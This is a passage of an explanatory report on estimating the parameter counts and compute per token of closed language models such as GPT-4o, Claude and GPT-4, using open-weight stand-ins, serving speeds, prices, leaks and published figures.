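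Total size alone doesn't determine compute per token. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports 49 billion active parameters for Mistral's newest large model. Faisal (2026), in *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*, reports 55 billion active parameters out of 1.1 trillion for Amazon's Ergo. Doubling these active counts gives 98 and 110 billion FLOPs per token, so Ergo needs 1.7 times as much compute as Kimi K2 at nearly the same total size. A larger model can also need much less compute than a smaller one. *Beyond Query Memorization* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B with 235 billion total and 22 billion active parameters, which gives 44 billion FLOPs per token. Llama 3 70B has less than a third as many total parameters but needs 140 billion FLOPs per token.

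### Kimi K3 and the meaning of "layer"

Kimi K3 has the same width as Kimi K2 and about 1.5 times as many layers, so the formula estimates that it uses 1.5 times K2's compute per token. The true figure is 3.25 times K2's compute, because each token in K3 uses 16 routed experts and two shared ones, each with a width of 3,072.

The general formula also overcounts this model's active parameters unless the analyst reads the configuration closely. Eighteen experts of that width, applied to a vector of 7,168 numbers, would have 109 billion active parameters in the 92 layers that contain experts, which is more than the 104 billion active parameters in the entire model. The discrepancy arises because the model has a "Latent MoE Dimension" of 3,584, listed on the *Kimi K3* card. The layer shrinks each token's vector to this length, half the original, before the routed experts process it, which halves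 the size of each expert's matrices. Raschka describes the same technique in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models.

With the shorter vector, a routed expert has 33 million parameters. With 896 routed experts in each of 92 layers, that makes 2.72 trillion parameters, close to the published total of 2.8 trillion. The 16 routed experts that a token uses have 10.3 × d² parameters per layer. Attention, the two shared experts and the matrices that shrink and restore the vector add more, so each token uses far more than 12 × d² parameters per layer.

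The formula also assumes that each layer has its own feed-forward part, which isn't true of every model's listed layers. Nemotron 3 Super is listed with 88 layers, but Raschka's breakdown shows that 40 contain only experts, eight contain only attention, and 40 contain only Mamba-2, an alternative to attention that carries a running summary of the text. A standard layer would combine one block of experts with one block of attention or Mamba-2, so the model has the equivalent of about 44 standard layers, and using L = 88 roughly doubles the correct count. Kimi K3's listed count does fit the formula, although the model uses two kinds of attention. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) finds 69 layers of one kind and 24 of the other in the released configuration. These add up to the 93 layers on the model card, and each has its own feed-forward part.

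## How is an open stand-in chosen, and how much does the choice matter?

To apply 24 × L × d² to a closed model, an analyst takes L and d from an open-weight model close to the closed model's guessed size, and rescales them if the sizes differ.

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons Learned*, chose open stand-ins for two OpenAI models. They wanted to compare the compute used by GPT-4o and by a team of three small open models to rewrite code so that it runs faster. They assumed 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o, a guess from an earlier paper, and 8 billion for the cheaper GPT-4o mini. Llama 3 8B matched the size they assumed for GPT-4o mini, so they used its 32 layers and width of 4,096 unchanged, which gives 12.9 billion FLOPs per token. No Llama model has about 200 billion parameters, so for GPT-4o they took the 405-billion-parameter model, kept its width of 16,384 and cut its 126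 layers to 63. This gives 24 × 63 × 16,384², or 406 billion FLOPs per token.

### Rescaling a stand-in

Halving the layers halves L × d², and with it the number of parameters in the layers. But developers who build one design at several sizes usually change depth and width together. Llama 3 405B is four times as wide as Llama 3 8B and has almost four times as many layers. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a study of training small models to imitate larger ones, keeps the ratio of width to layers fixed across its models. If that ratio is r, then L = d / r, and the parameter count becomes:

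N = 12 × L × d² = 12 × d³ / r

Size therefore grows with the cube of the width. Doubling both the width and the number of layers gives eight times as many parameters, and increasing each by 26 percent doubles the size. To shrink Llama 3 405B to 200 billion parameters this way, an analyst would multiply its width and number of layers by the cube root of 200/405, about 0.79.

| How to shrink Llama 3 405B to about 200 billion parameters | Layers | Width | 24 × L × d² (billion FLOPs) |
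|---|---|---|---|
| Remove layers only | 63 | 16,384 | 406 |
| Shrink both in proportion | 100 | 12,950 | 402 |
| Narrow the layers only | 126 | 11,514 | 401 |

All three shapes give about 400 billion FLOPs, which is twice 200 billion. Rescaling to a chosen size fixes L × d², and the formula depends on nothing else. Liu and colleagues could have skipped Llama altogether and doubled the size they had assumed. (The procedure does leave room for a slip. Halving both the layers and the width gives a model of about 51 billion parameters and only 101 billion FLOPs per token.)

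The calculation also assumes that each rescaled layer still has 12 × d² parameters. This can hold even with gated feed-forward parts, which use three matrices instead of the standard two. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) explains that developers typically make these parts 8/3 times as wide as the model to keep the parameter count the same, and *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) uses that width throughout. Llama 3's feed-forward parts are wider, but its layers still have close to 12 × d² parameters.

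Mixture-of-experts models are harder to rescale because their total size can change in two ways that affect compute differently, and the target size alone doesn't favour either. Suppose an analyst wants to shrink Kimi K2 from 1 trillion parameters to 200 billion. The analyst could remove about 300 of the 385 experts in each layer, which would leave compute at 64 billion FLOPs per token because each token would still use nine experts. Or the analyst could shrink everything in proportion, which would reduce compute to 13 billion FLOPs per token.

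### GPT-4o with two stand-ins

GPT-3, like Llama, could stand in for a model of 200 billion parameters. At 175 billion, it is close enough in size that an analyst might use it without rescaling. With 96 layers and a width of 12,288, it needs about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token.

Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B is about as close on the other side, with 235 billion parameters. Its configuration file lists 94 layers and a width of 4,096, so the formula gives 24 × 94 × 4,096², or 38 billion FLOPs per token. Doubling its 22 billion active parameters gives 44 billion. Both estimates are about 4 × 10¹⁰, roughly an eighth or a ninth of the GPT-3 figure.

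GPT-3 and Qwen3 have almost the same number of layers, but GPT-3 is exactly three times as wide, so its squared width is nine times as large. Qwen3 can be this narrow at a similar total size because most of its parameters are in experts.

Choosing an open model by release date doesn't settle much, because models released around the same time can have very different ratios of total to active parameters. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and several open models are closer to it in date than GPT-3 (2020) or Qwen3 (2025). Meta had released Llama 3 70B, a dense model, the month before. Mistral had also released Mixtral 8x22B, and Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* gives its ratio as about 3.6 to 1. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 came out a month after GPT-4o, with 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters active, a ratio of 11 to 1.

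The next table keeps GPT-4o's assumed total at 200 billion and changes only the active share, using the share in each open model.

| Stand-in | Active share | Active parameters out of 200 billion | FLOPs per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any dense model | 100% | 200 billion | 400 billion |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 28% | 56 billion | 111 billion |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17% | 35 billion | 69 billion |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 9.4% | 19 billion | 37 billion |
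| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.5% | 11 billion | 22 billion |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.4% | 8.8 billion | 18 billion |
| Kimi K2 | 3.2% | 6.4 billion | 13 billion |

The highest estimate is 31 times the lowest. Epoch AI thinks its estimate of 200 billion total parameters for GPT-4o could be off by roughly a factor of two, giving a fourfold range of 100 to 400 billion. The unknown active share therefore adds much more uncertainty for GPT-4o than the unknown total size.

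### Four ways to match

Analysts mostly match by *total parameters*, because that is what people usually guess about closed models. As the table shows, the most important number then comes from the stand-in.

Matching by *active parameters* avoids the problem, but only if the closed model's active count is known. In that case, it is better to double the count to get FLOPs per token than to use a stand-in's layers and width, which only adds error. For example, Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters and Mistral Large 2411 has 123 billion, so either would be a fair stand-in for a model with about 110 billion. The formula based on layers and width gives 115 billion FLOPs per token for Kimi K3 and 319 billion for Mistral Large 2411, but the correct figures are 208 billion and 246 billion.

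An analyst could choose the open model whose *price* matches the closed model's, but this could overstate the closed model's compute if its price includes a larger profit margin. Many companies compete to host open models, so their prices should be fairly near cost. Epoch AI reports that hosts charged an average of $3.50 per million output tokens for Llama 3.1 405B, while Liu and colleagues record that OpenAI charged $10 for the same number from GPT-4o in April 2025. If price were proportional to compute, GPT-4o would need 2.3 trillion FLOPs per token, nearly six times what a dense model of 200 billion parameters needs. OpenAI's profit margin could account for much of the gap, but nobody outside the company knows what it is.

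The last option is to match by *ability*, choosing an open model that scores about as well as the closed one. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Epoch AI measured 49 percent for GPT-4o, 51 percent for Llama 3.1 405B and 49 percent for Mistral Large 2. Those differences are within the margin of error, but Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 billion FLOPs per token, while Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, needs 246 billion. For GPT-4o mini, which scored 40 percent, the nearest Llama is the 70-billion-parameter version, which scored 38 percent and needs 140 billion FLOPs per token. That is about eleven times the estimate that Liu and colleagues got from Llama 3 8B.

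A model's ability is a poor guide to its size because ability also depends on training, which keeps improving. Llama 2 70B scored 25 percent on the same test, no better than guessing among four options. Llama 3 70B, released nine months later, scored 38 percent. The two are the same size and need about the same compute per token, but Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

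Over a longer period, the effect makes the method useless. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33 percent, and a year later Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 35 percent. An analyst who used Gemma as the stand-in would conclude that GPT-4 needs 54 billion FLOPs per token, but the usual estimate of GPT-4's size, 1.8 trillion parameters, is 67 times Gemma's. Repeating the exercise each year with the latest open models would produce lower and lower estimates of GPT-4's compute, although the model hadn't changed. This shows no sign of stopping, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) predicts that smaller and cheaper models will keep matching the current frontier quickly.

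Sometimes no open model performs as well as the closed one. When OpenAI's reasoning model o1 came out, it scored 20 percentage points above Microsoft's Phi-4, the best downloadable model in Epoch AI's results. Phi-4 has only 14 billion parameters but had overtaken Llama 3.1 405B. Part of o1's lead came from its long reasoning, which needn't add any compute per token.

### Do closed models resemble open ones?

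One argument for using open models as stand-ins is that designers who face the same hardware limits should arrive at similar models. Apart from Google, which has its own chips, most companies run their models on NVIDIA's, so their designers face similar limits. Memory is scarce, moving parameters takes time, and large, regular matrix multiplications run fastest.

Published research also leads labs toward similar designs. Moonshot AI and Mistral both built models with exactly DeepSeek-V3's layer count and width. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can read DeepSeek's papers too, and they are unlikely to ignore a technique that makes their models cheaper to run. Epoch AI uses similar reasoning to conclude that GPT-4o is probably a mixture-of-experts model, citing reports that GPT-4 was one, along with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and nearly all of DeepSeek's models. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are direct evidence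 that the company builds mixture-of-experts transformers with much the same parts as other developers use.

These arguments are good evidence about which components a closed model uses, but much weaker evidence about their proportions. For example, OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models together, but one activates 17 percent of its parameters per token and the other 4.4 percent. Estimating GPT-4o's active share from them therefore leaves a roughly fourfold range.

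Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was a mixture-of-experts model, but a note in Epoch AI's benchmark data describes Gemini 1.5 Flash as a dense model trained to imitate it. An analyst who assumed that Flash was a scaled-down Pro would have got the most important choice wrong by picking a mixture-of-experts stand-in instead of a dense one.

The agreement among open models is also weaker evidence than it looks. Moonshot AI and Mistral seem to have started from DeepSeek's published design, so their models aren't independent evidence of which designs suit the hardware. A company with its own unpublished research could have chosen a different design. Epoch AI, which used Kimi K2.6 as its stand-in in 2026, acknowledges that outsiders know little about how closed frontier models differ from Kimi K2.6.

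Leading closed models may also be larger than any open one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and beyond that size the analyst has no open model to copy and must extrapolate. The compute estimate then depends on whether the analyst changes the number of experts or the size of the layers, as it did when shrinking Kimi K2.

How useful the resemblance is depends on what else the analyst knows about the closed model. Eleven of the open mixture-of-experts models with more than 200 billion parameters, from DeepSeek-Coder-V2 in 2024 to Kimi K3 and Amazon's Ergo in 2026, have active shares between 3 and 9 percent. Google says Gemini 3 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, so it seems reasonable to assume that its share is in or near that range. The share then adds about a threefold uncertainty to the estimate, and the guess at total size may well add more. GPT-4o could still be dense or have an active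 share like Mixtral 8x22B's 28 percent, so its range is ten times as wide.

### What published estimates do

Published estimates for closed models rarely include the number of layers or the width. Most researchers assume a parameter count and double it to estimate compute per token, but Liu and colleagues are an exception.

For GPT-4o, Epoch AI takes the top of its range for total size, 400 billion parameters, and assumes a quarter are active, which gives 100 billion active parameters and 200 billion FLOPs per token. It chose these numbers to err on the high side. With its central estimate of 200 billion total parameters and the same active share, the result would be 100 billion FLOPs per token, a quarter of what Liu and colleagues got from the same total.

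Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024), in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, estimated the compute of GPT-3 and GPT-4 to compare methods of checking whether a generated image matches its prompt. They doubled each model's total parameter count to get FLOPs per token, using sizes reported by the research firm SemiAnalysis, and claim only that the orders of magnitude are right. If GPT-4 is a mixture-of-experts model, as SemiAnalysis reported, doubling the total overstates its compute. Their GPT-3 figures also look too high. For two of the methods, the published totals imply 700 billion FLOPs per GPT-3 token, twice the correct number, so they may have doubled the parameter count twice.

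Tools that estimate environmental impact also start from an assumed size. *EcoLogits* (Rincé and Banse, 2025) describes its parameter counts for closed models as "educated guesses". An online tracker from Haverford College takes a figure of 300 billion active parameters for GPT from Rincé's work and uses it in an equation for response time. At two FLOPs per active parameter, that figure would give 600 billion FLOPs per token. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) uses the measured speeds of open models instead of a FLOP count, but it too relies on a guess that GPT-4o is in the same size range as those models.

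The two approaches differ less than they seem to, because choosing a layer count and a width amounts to choosing an active parameter count. A stand-in makes the estimate look more detailed but adds no information about the closed model.

Whether the choice of stand-in matters depends on the conclusion it supports. Saxon and colleagues report that image-checking methods that use GPT-4 need about a million times as much compute as the simplest methods. If their highest estimate were 30 times too high, that method would still need tens of thousands of times as much compute as the simplest ones.

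Liu and colleagues have much less room for error. They conclude that their team of small models produces faster code than GPT-4o with "similar resources". In their main experiment, the team processed 1.4 million tokens, split evenly among three models, using 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. GPT-4o processed 48,615 tokens, using 2.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs at 406 billion FLOPs per token. With Qwen3-235B-A22B as the stand-in, GPT-4o's total would fall to 1.8 × 10¹⁵, and the team would have used 13 times as much compute. Their dollar cost comparison, about $0.33 for each, would not change, because it uses OpenAI's listed prices and does not depend on GPT-4o's size.

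## How are closed models' sizes guessed from prices, speeds and leaks?

Nearly all the estimates for GPT-4o so far start from a guess of about 200 billion parameters. To make such guesses, analysts usually work backwards from a service's speed and price, or repeat leaks and executives' remarks. A newer approach tests how many obscure facts a model can recall. Working backwards from speed and price requires a theory of what it costs to run a model.

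### What limits the speed of a reply

To generate a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory and do arithmetic with them. It can do both at once, so the slower of the two determines how long the token takes. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a dense model on one chip with short texts:

Time per token = the larger of (p × N / B) and (2 × N × b / C)

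Here N is the number of parameters, p is the number of bytes per parameter, and B is the number of bytes the chip can fetch per second. C is the chip's speed in FLOP/s, and b is the *batch size*, the number of requests the chip handles together.

An NVIDIA H100 can fetch about 3.3 trillion bytes per second and do about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers. For Llama 3 70B, at one byte per parameter, the two times are:

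- Fetching the parameters: 70 billion / 3.3 trillion = 21 milliseconds
- Arithmetic: 140 billion / (2 × 10¹⁵) = 0.07 milliseconds for each request in the batch

With a single user, the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for data from memory. Each fetch can serve a whole batch of users, so the chip could produce a token for each of about 300 users in the same 21 milliseconds, and each would still get about 47 tokens per second. At Erdil's assumed rent of $2 an hour, the cost per million tokens would fall from about $12 to about 4 cents. For real chips, Erdil assumes that memory bandwidth reaches 75 percent of its peak and arithmetic speed reaches 70 percent.

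When chips process a prompt, they load the model's weights from memory once for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic limits their speed. The cost of an input token is then roughly proportional to the number of active parameters, and the input price is therefore a better clue to FLOPs per token than the output speed.

Price is still a weak clue to a model's size because it includes an unknown profit. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, a DeepLearning.AI article, gives an input price of $5 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.5. Five dollars would rent an H100 for two and a half hours, long enough to process a million tokens with a model of 6.3 trillion active parameters. Kimi K3, the largest open model in the earlier comparison, has 104 billion active parameters.

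Speed is a weaker guide to compute per token for mixture-of-experts models, because different tokens in a batch use different experts. Erdil calculates that if a token has a 1 in s chance of using any given expert, the chips must fetch a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b of the experts for a batch of b tokens. DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of its 256 routed experts per token, so s is 32. A batch of one token requires 3 percent of the experts, a batch of 32 requires 64 percent, and a batch of 100 requires 96 percent. A busy service therefore fetches almost the whole model for each batch, although each token uses only 5.5 percent of the parameters. Its speed mostly indicates the total parameter count, which doesn't determine FLOPs per token.

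Large models run on many chips, which share the work of fetching data from memory but have to exchange results several times in every layer. Adding chips reduces the time spent fetching but increases the time spent communicating. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* summarises the combined effect in a rule of thumb that a dense model's speed is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its parameter count. Starting from 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B, the rule predicts 135 for a model with 70 billion parameters and 56 for one with 405 billion. Erdil found both figures consistent with the speeds of leading hosts. The rule also fits Google's PaLM models, whose best times per token were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

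The same rule makes it hard to infer size from speed, because reversing a square root squares the error. If a model runs twice as fast as an analyst would expect for its size, the analyst will estimate a quarter of its true size. A model's shape also affects its speed. In Erdil's approximation for large models, the shortest possible time per token is proportional to L × d^(2/3), so extra layers slow a model more than extra width does. Doubling the number of layers and narrowing them by 29 percent leaves 24 × L × d² unchanged but adds 59 percent to the time per token.

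### GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024

In December 2024, Erdil used speeds, prices and an internal Epoch AI model of serving costs to estimate the sizes of two leading models.

| Model | Output tokens per second | Price per million output tokens | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original) | not given | $60 | 1.8 trillion (leaked) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | at most about 55 | $30 | not given |
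| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 100 to 150 | $10 | about 200 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 | about 400 billion |

The cost model predicted how fast and cheaply NVIDIA's H200 chips, at $3 an hour, could run GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it. Only versions much smaller than GPT-4 could comfortably exceed 100 tokens per second. After allowing for OpenAI's profit, Erdil put GPT-4o at around an eighth of GPT-4's size, give or take a factor of two.

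The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is based on less evidence. A very efficient provider might have broken even serving GPT-4 itself at Sonnet's speed and price. Erdil assumed that Anthropic charged well above cost, which implies a smaller model, and also considered that Sonnet hardly slowed down on texts of 100,000 tokens. The figure of 400 billion parameters is a judgement based on both points.

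Cruder comparisons give larger sizes for GPT-4o than Erdil's estimate. Its output price was a sixth of the original GPT-4's, which would suggest 300 billion parameters if price were proportional to size. If GPT-4 Turbo was as large as GPT-4, the square-root rule gives between 240 and 540 billion, depending on which of GPT-4o's speeds is used. So Erdil's lower figure depends heavily on how much profit OpenAI was making.

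It also depends on GPT-4's leaked size, and on its leaked proportions if the scaled-down versions kept them. According to the leak, GPT-4 activates about 280 billion parameters per token. An eighth of that is 35 billion parameters, which require 70 billion FLOPs per token. This is about a third of Epoch AI's later, deliberately high estimate of 200 billion.

These figures describe models from 2024 and are a poor guide to later ones. Erdil estimated around an 80 percent chance that most of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4.

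### Claude Opus from its speed on one cloud

A 2026 Substack post estimates the sizes of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 by comparing their speeds with those of open models on the same cloud provider, which avoids modelling the hardware. The open models' active parameter counts are public. Multiplying an open model's active parameters by its speed gives the rate at which the provider's chips appear to fetch parameters. Dividing that rate by Claude's speed gives the estimate of Claude's active parameters.

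Suppose, for illustration, that Google's Vertex cloud ran Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, at 100 tokens per second. Its apparent rate would be 3.2 trillion parameters per second. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.5 (Non-reasoning) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析*, a page of speed tests, lists Opus 4.5 at 49 tokens per second on Vertex. Dividing the Kimi K2 rate by this speed would give Opus 65 billion active parameters, or 130 billion FLOPs per token.

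But a busy service fetches nearly all of Kimi K2's experts, not just the 32 billion parameters that one token uses, so the calculation should arguably start from K2's total of 1 trillion parameters. That gives Opus a total of about 2 trillion. Opus would again have 65 billion active parameters if its active share were 3.2 percent, like K2's, but about 180 billion if the share were 9 percent, which is near the top of the range for large open models. If messages between chips limit the speed, the square-root rule would make Opus more than four times as large as K2 instead of twice.

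The comparison also assumes that the provider stores both models in the same number format. If Claude's parameters took one byte each and the open model's took half a byte, the method would make Claude look twice as large as it is.

Comparing two models served by the same provider removes some differences in hardware and software, as long as the provider runs both on the same chips. Amazon and Google design their own AI chips and also rent out NVIDIA's, so outsiders can't be sure that two models served by either company run on the same chips.

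The similar speeds of Opus 4.5 across services give a reason to doubt size estimates based on speed. Artificial Analysis lists the model at 54 tokens per second on Amazon, 51 on Microsoft's Azure, 50 from Anthropic directly and 49 on Vertex, all at the same price. Four services with different equipment would be unlikely to have speeds within about 10 percent of each other by chance. Perhaps Anthropic aims for a certain speed and the services adjust their batch sizes and chip counts to reach it. In that case, the speed reflects a commercial decision as much as the size of the model.

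Newer hardware leaves more room for such decisions. Epoch AI lists the memory bandwidth of a rack of NVIDIA's GB200 chips as 576 trillion bytes per second. At half a byte per parameter, the rack could read all of a 1-trillion-parameter model in under a millisecond. At 50 tokens per second, it has 20 milliseconds per token, enough in principle to read 23 trillion parameters, which would just fit in its memory. The practical limit is lower because a real service also reads key-value caches and passes messages between chips, but 50 tokens per second on such a rack still rules out very few sizes.

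### How the method does on open models

Open models show how misleading speeds and prices can be. Erdil calculated the speed and cost that an efficient provider would choose for several models on H100 chips. The table compares these figures with compute per token for four of the models, using the leaked design for GPT-4.

| Model | FLOPs per token (billions) | Total parameters (billions) | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
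|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74 | 671 | 116 | $1.10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 140 | 70 | 107 | $0.27 |
| GPT-4 | 560 | 1,800 | 61 | $4.53 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 | 405 | 61 | $1.31 |

DeepSeek-V3 needs about half as many FLOPs per token as Llama 3 70B but costs four times as much to run. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B reach the same speed, although GPT-4 has more than four times as many total parameters and needs less arithmetic. Part of the cost difference among the four models comes from number formats, since Erdil assumed two bytes per parameter for GPT-4 and one for the others. Ranking the models' compute by cost would give a badly wrong order.

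Market prices are noisier than calculated costs. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares what different companies charged for the same open models around the end of 2024. The prices are for a mix of three input tokens for every output token.

| Model | Cheapest, per million tokens | Most expensive | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | $0.20 | $2.90 | 14.5 |
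| Llama 3.1 405B | $0.90 | $9.50 | 10.6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | $0.60 | $3.00 | 5 |

Even one company's prices can be a poor guide to model size. Amazon charged $2.86 for Llama 3 70B and $0.72 for Llama 3.1 70B, a newer model of the same size. SemiAnalysis attributes some of the lower prices to better serving software or a different cost structure. MIRI adds that some customers may stay with an expensive provider because their employer already has a contract with it.

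The lowest price for each model follows size much more closely. MIRI fitted a line to these prices for dense models and got about $0.03 plus $0.02 per ten billion parameters. Applying that line to the most expensive offer for Llama 3.1 70B would give an estimate of about 1.4 trillion parameters, 20 times the model's real size.

A closed model has no competing hosts to push its price down, so MIRI treats the size given by the line as a maximum. Assuming dense models, the maximum is 2.8 trillion parameters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2 trillion for GPT-4o. MIRI thinks both figures are probably well above the true sizes. The profit margin is also uncertain. MIRI estimated that OpenAI had charged 2, 4.5 or 18 times what the original GPT-4 cost to run, depending on which set of open-model prices MIRI used for comparison.

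Converting a price into a dense model's size also tends to overstate the compute of a mixture-of-experts model. Of the five such models MIRI examined, three were priced like a dense model between their active and total sizes, and two cost more than a dense model of their total size would. Using separate input prices doesn't solve the problem, since some hosts charge the same for input as for output even though reading a prompt should cost them less.

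*Speculative decoding* can make a model seem smaller than it is when its size is guessed from its speed. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model then checks them all in one forward pass and keeps those it accepts. The output has the same statistical properties as if the large model had written every token, but it arrives sooner. Erdil calculates that the technique raises the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second. An analyst who didn't know about it and applied the square-root rule would estimate that the model had about 98 billion parameters.

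Speculative decoding also increases the compute for each token the customer receives, because the large model checks some drafted tokens that it then rejects. If it checks four tokens at a time and accepts each with 80 percent probability, Erdil's formula gives an average of 2.95 tokens per pass, so the large model does about 36 percent more arithmetic per token delivered. Its higher speed also makes it look smaller when size is estimated from speed.

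### The GPT-4 leak

Many other estimates, including Erdil's for GPT-4o, start from GPT-4's leaked size. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) reports that in June 2023 George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, described GPT-4 as eight models of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. Soumith Chintala, a well-known AI engineer, responded that he "might have heard the same".

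In July, Patel and Wong (2023) gave a more detailed account in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, a SemiAnalysis report for paying subscribers. They wrote that they had gathered information from many sources, and others soon posted the contents online. According to The Decoder's summary, GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters, 120 layers and 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which process each token. LMU Munich's *Leaked Details on GPT-4* adds that every token also uses about 55 billion attention parameters.

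These numbers are consistent with each other. Sixteen experts and the attention parameters add up to 1.83 trillion parameters. Two experts and the attention parameters add up to 277 billion, close to the leaked active count of 280 billion. Doubling 280 billion gives 560 billion FLOPs per token. The LMU page gives this as "560 TFLOPs", which is a thousand times too high.

Hotz's version has nearly the same total, about 1.8 trillion parameters, but would imply different compute per token. If each token used two of his eight models, GPT-4 would have 440 billion active parameters and need 880 billion FLOPs per token.

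The leak gives a layer count but no width, so applying 24 × L × d² requires estimating the width. If attention has the standard 4 × d² parameters per layer, its 55 billion parameters across 120 layers imply a width of about 10,700. The formula then gives 330 billion FLOPs per token, about 40 percent below the leaked figure.

Patel and Wong also argue from speed that GPT-4 uses only some of its parameters for each token. They calculate that eight H100s could not run a dense model of a trillion parameters at 33 tokens per second, yet OpenAI was serving a larger model at human reading speed on older chips. Their conclusion is probably right, but the speed is weaker evidence for it than it seems. With two of 16 experts active per token, a batch of 32 tokens requires 99 percent of the experts, so a busy service would have to fetch almost all the parameters anyway. Spreading the model over more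 chips also increases speed, and the leak describes clusters of 128.

Later support for the figure comes mainly from NVIDIA, which supplies OpenAI's chips. AIwire (2024), reporting on a speech by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gives GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion parameters. Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* describes a Huang presentation that listed a model called "GPT-MoE 1.8T" and says OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied the connection. NVIDIA's figure would confirm the leaked one only if NVIDIA knows GPT-4's real size from working with OpenAI, but it may have just picked a realistic example from the published leak.

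### The MEDEC figures

Many people have cited *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) as if it had revealed the sizes of closed models. The paper tests how well language models find and correct errors in clinical notes, and it lists approximate parameter counts for them: 175 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1.76 trillion for GPT-4, 200 billion for GPT-4o, 8 billion for GPT-4o mini, 100 billion for o1-mini and 300 billion for o1-preview.

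Ben Abacha and colleagues write that they took the model sizes in their list from public articles and "cannot vouch for their accuracy". Their footnote links to five web pages, including one by Thompson (2024), a commentator whose page on o1 gives his own estimate of its size. The list looked like a disclosure because several of the researchers work at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, introduced the numbers as "previously unknown model sizes".

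The paper is imprecise about model size. Its results table groups Gemini 2.0 Flash with models of about 100 to 300 billion parameters, although its list of models gives no size for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

MEDEC agrees with Erdil on GPT-4o but not on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Source | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Abacha and colleagues | 200 billion | 175 billion | public web articles |
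| Erdil | 200 billion | 400 billion | speed, price and a cost model |
| MIRI | at most 2 trillion | at most 2.8 trillion | price alone, assuming a dense model |

Erdil's figure for Sonnet deserves more weight than MEDEC's because he explains how he reached it. MEDEC estimates that Sonnet is slightly smaller than GPT-4o, while Erdil estimates that it is twice as large, which fits its lower speed and higher price. Their agreement on GPT-4o may not be independent confirmation, because an article that MEDEC drew on could have used the same speeds and prices as Erdil, or guessed.

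### Executives' remarks and newer models

Most public estimates of the sizes of 2026 models come from remarks and rumours. alby13 (2026), a personal blog, reports that Elon Musk described his company's Grok 4.20 as half the size of Claude Sonnet and a tenth the size of Claude Opus. The blog puts Grok 4.20 at half a trillion parameters, which would give Sonnet 1 trillion and Opus 5 trillion. Musk runs a competitor of Anthropic and may have been passing on a guess. If Opus has 5 trillion parameters and activates 3 to 9 percent of them per token, as large open models typically do, it needs 300 to 900 billion FLOPs per token.

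Musk is a better source on his own models. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reports that he put Grok 5 at 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4. His remarks together imply that Grok 4.20 is about a sixth the size of Grok 4, so a higher version number doesn't always mean a larger model.

GPT-6 Astra is rumoured to have 10 trillion parameters. 凤凰网's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, attributes the August 2026 version of the rumour to an X account called ChrisGPT and mentions similar claims from July. It names nobody at OpenAI as a source. The article also says Astra is more than five times the size of GPT-4, but OpenAI has never confirmed the size of either model.

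If the rumour is right, an active share of 3 to 9 percent would mean 0.6 to 1.8 trillion FLOPs per token. The 15 percent share in the GPT-4 leak would mean about 3 trillion.

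## Can a closed model's size be read from its outputs?

A model's answers contain evidence about its size that doesn't depend on prices, rumours or serving hardware. Without a search tool, a model can only recall facts stored in its parameters during training, and a larger model has room for more of them. Two studies from 2026 use this to estimate the sizes of closed models. Both estimate something close to the total parameter count, which isn't enough to determine the FLOPs per token.

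### Counting rare facts

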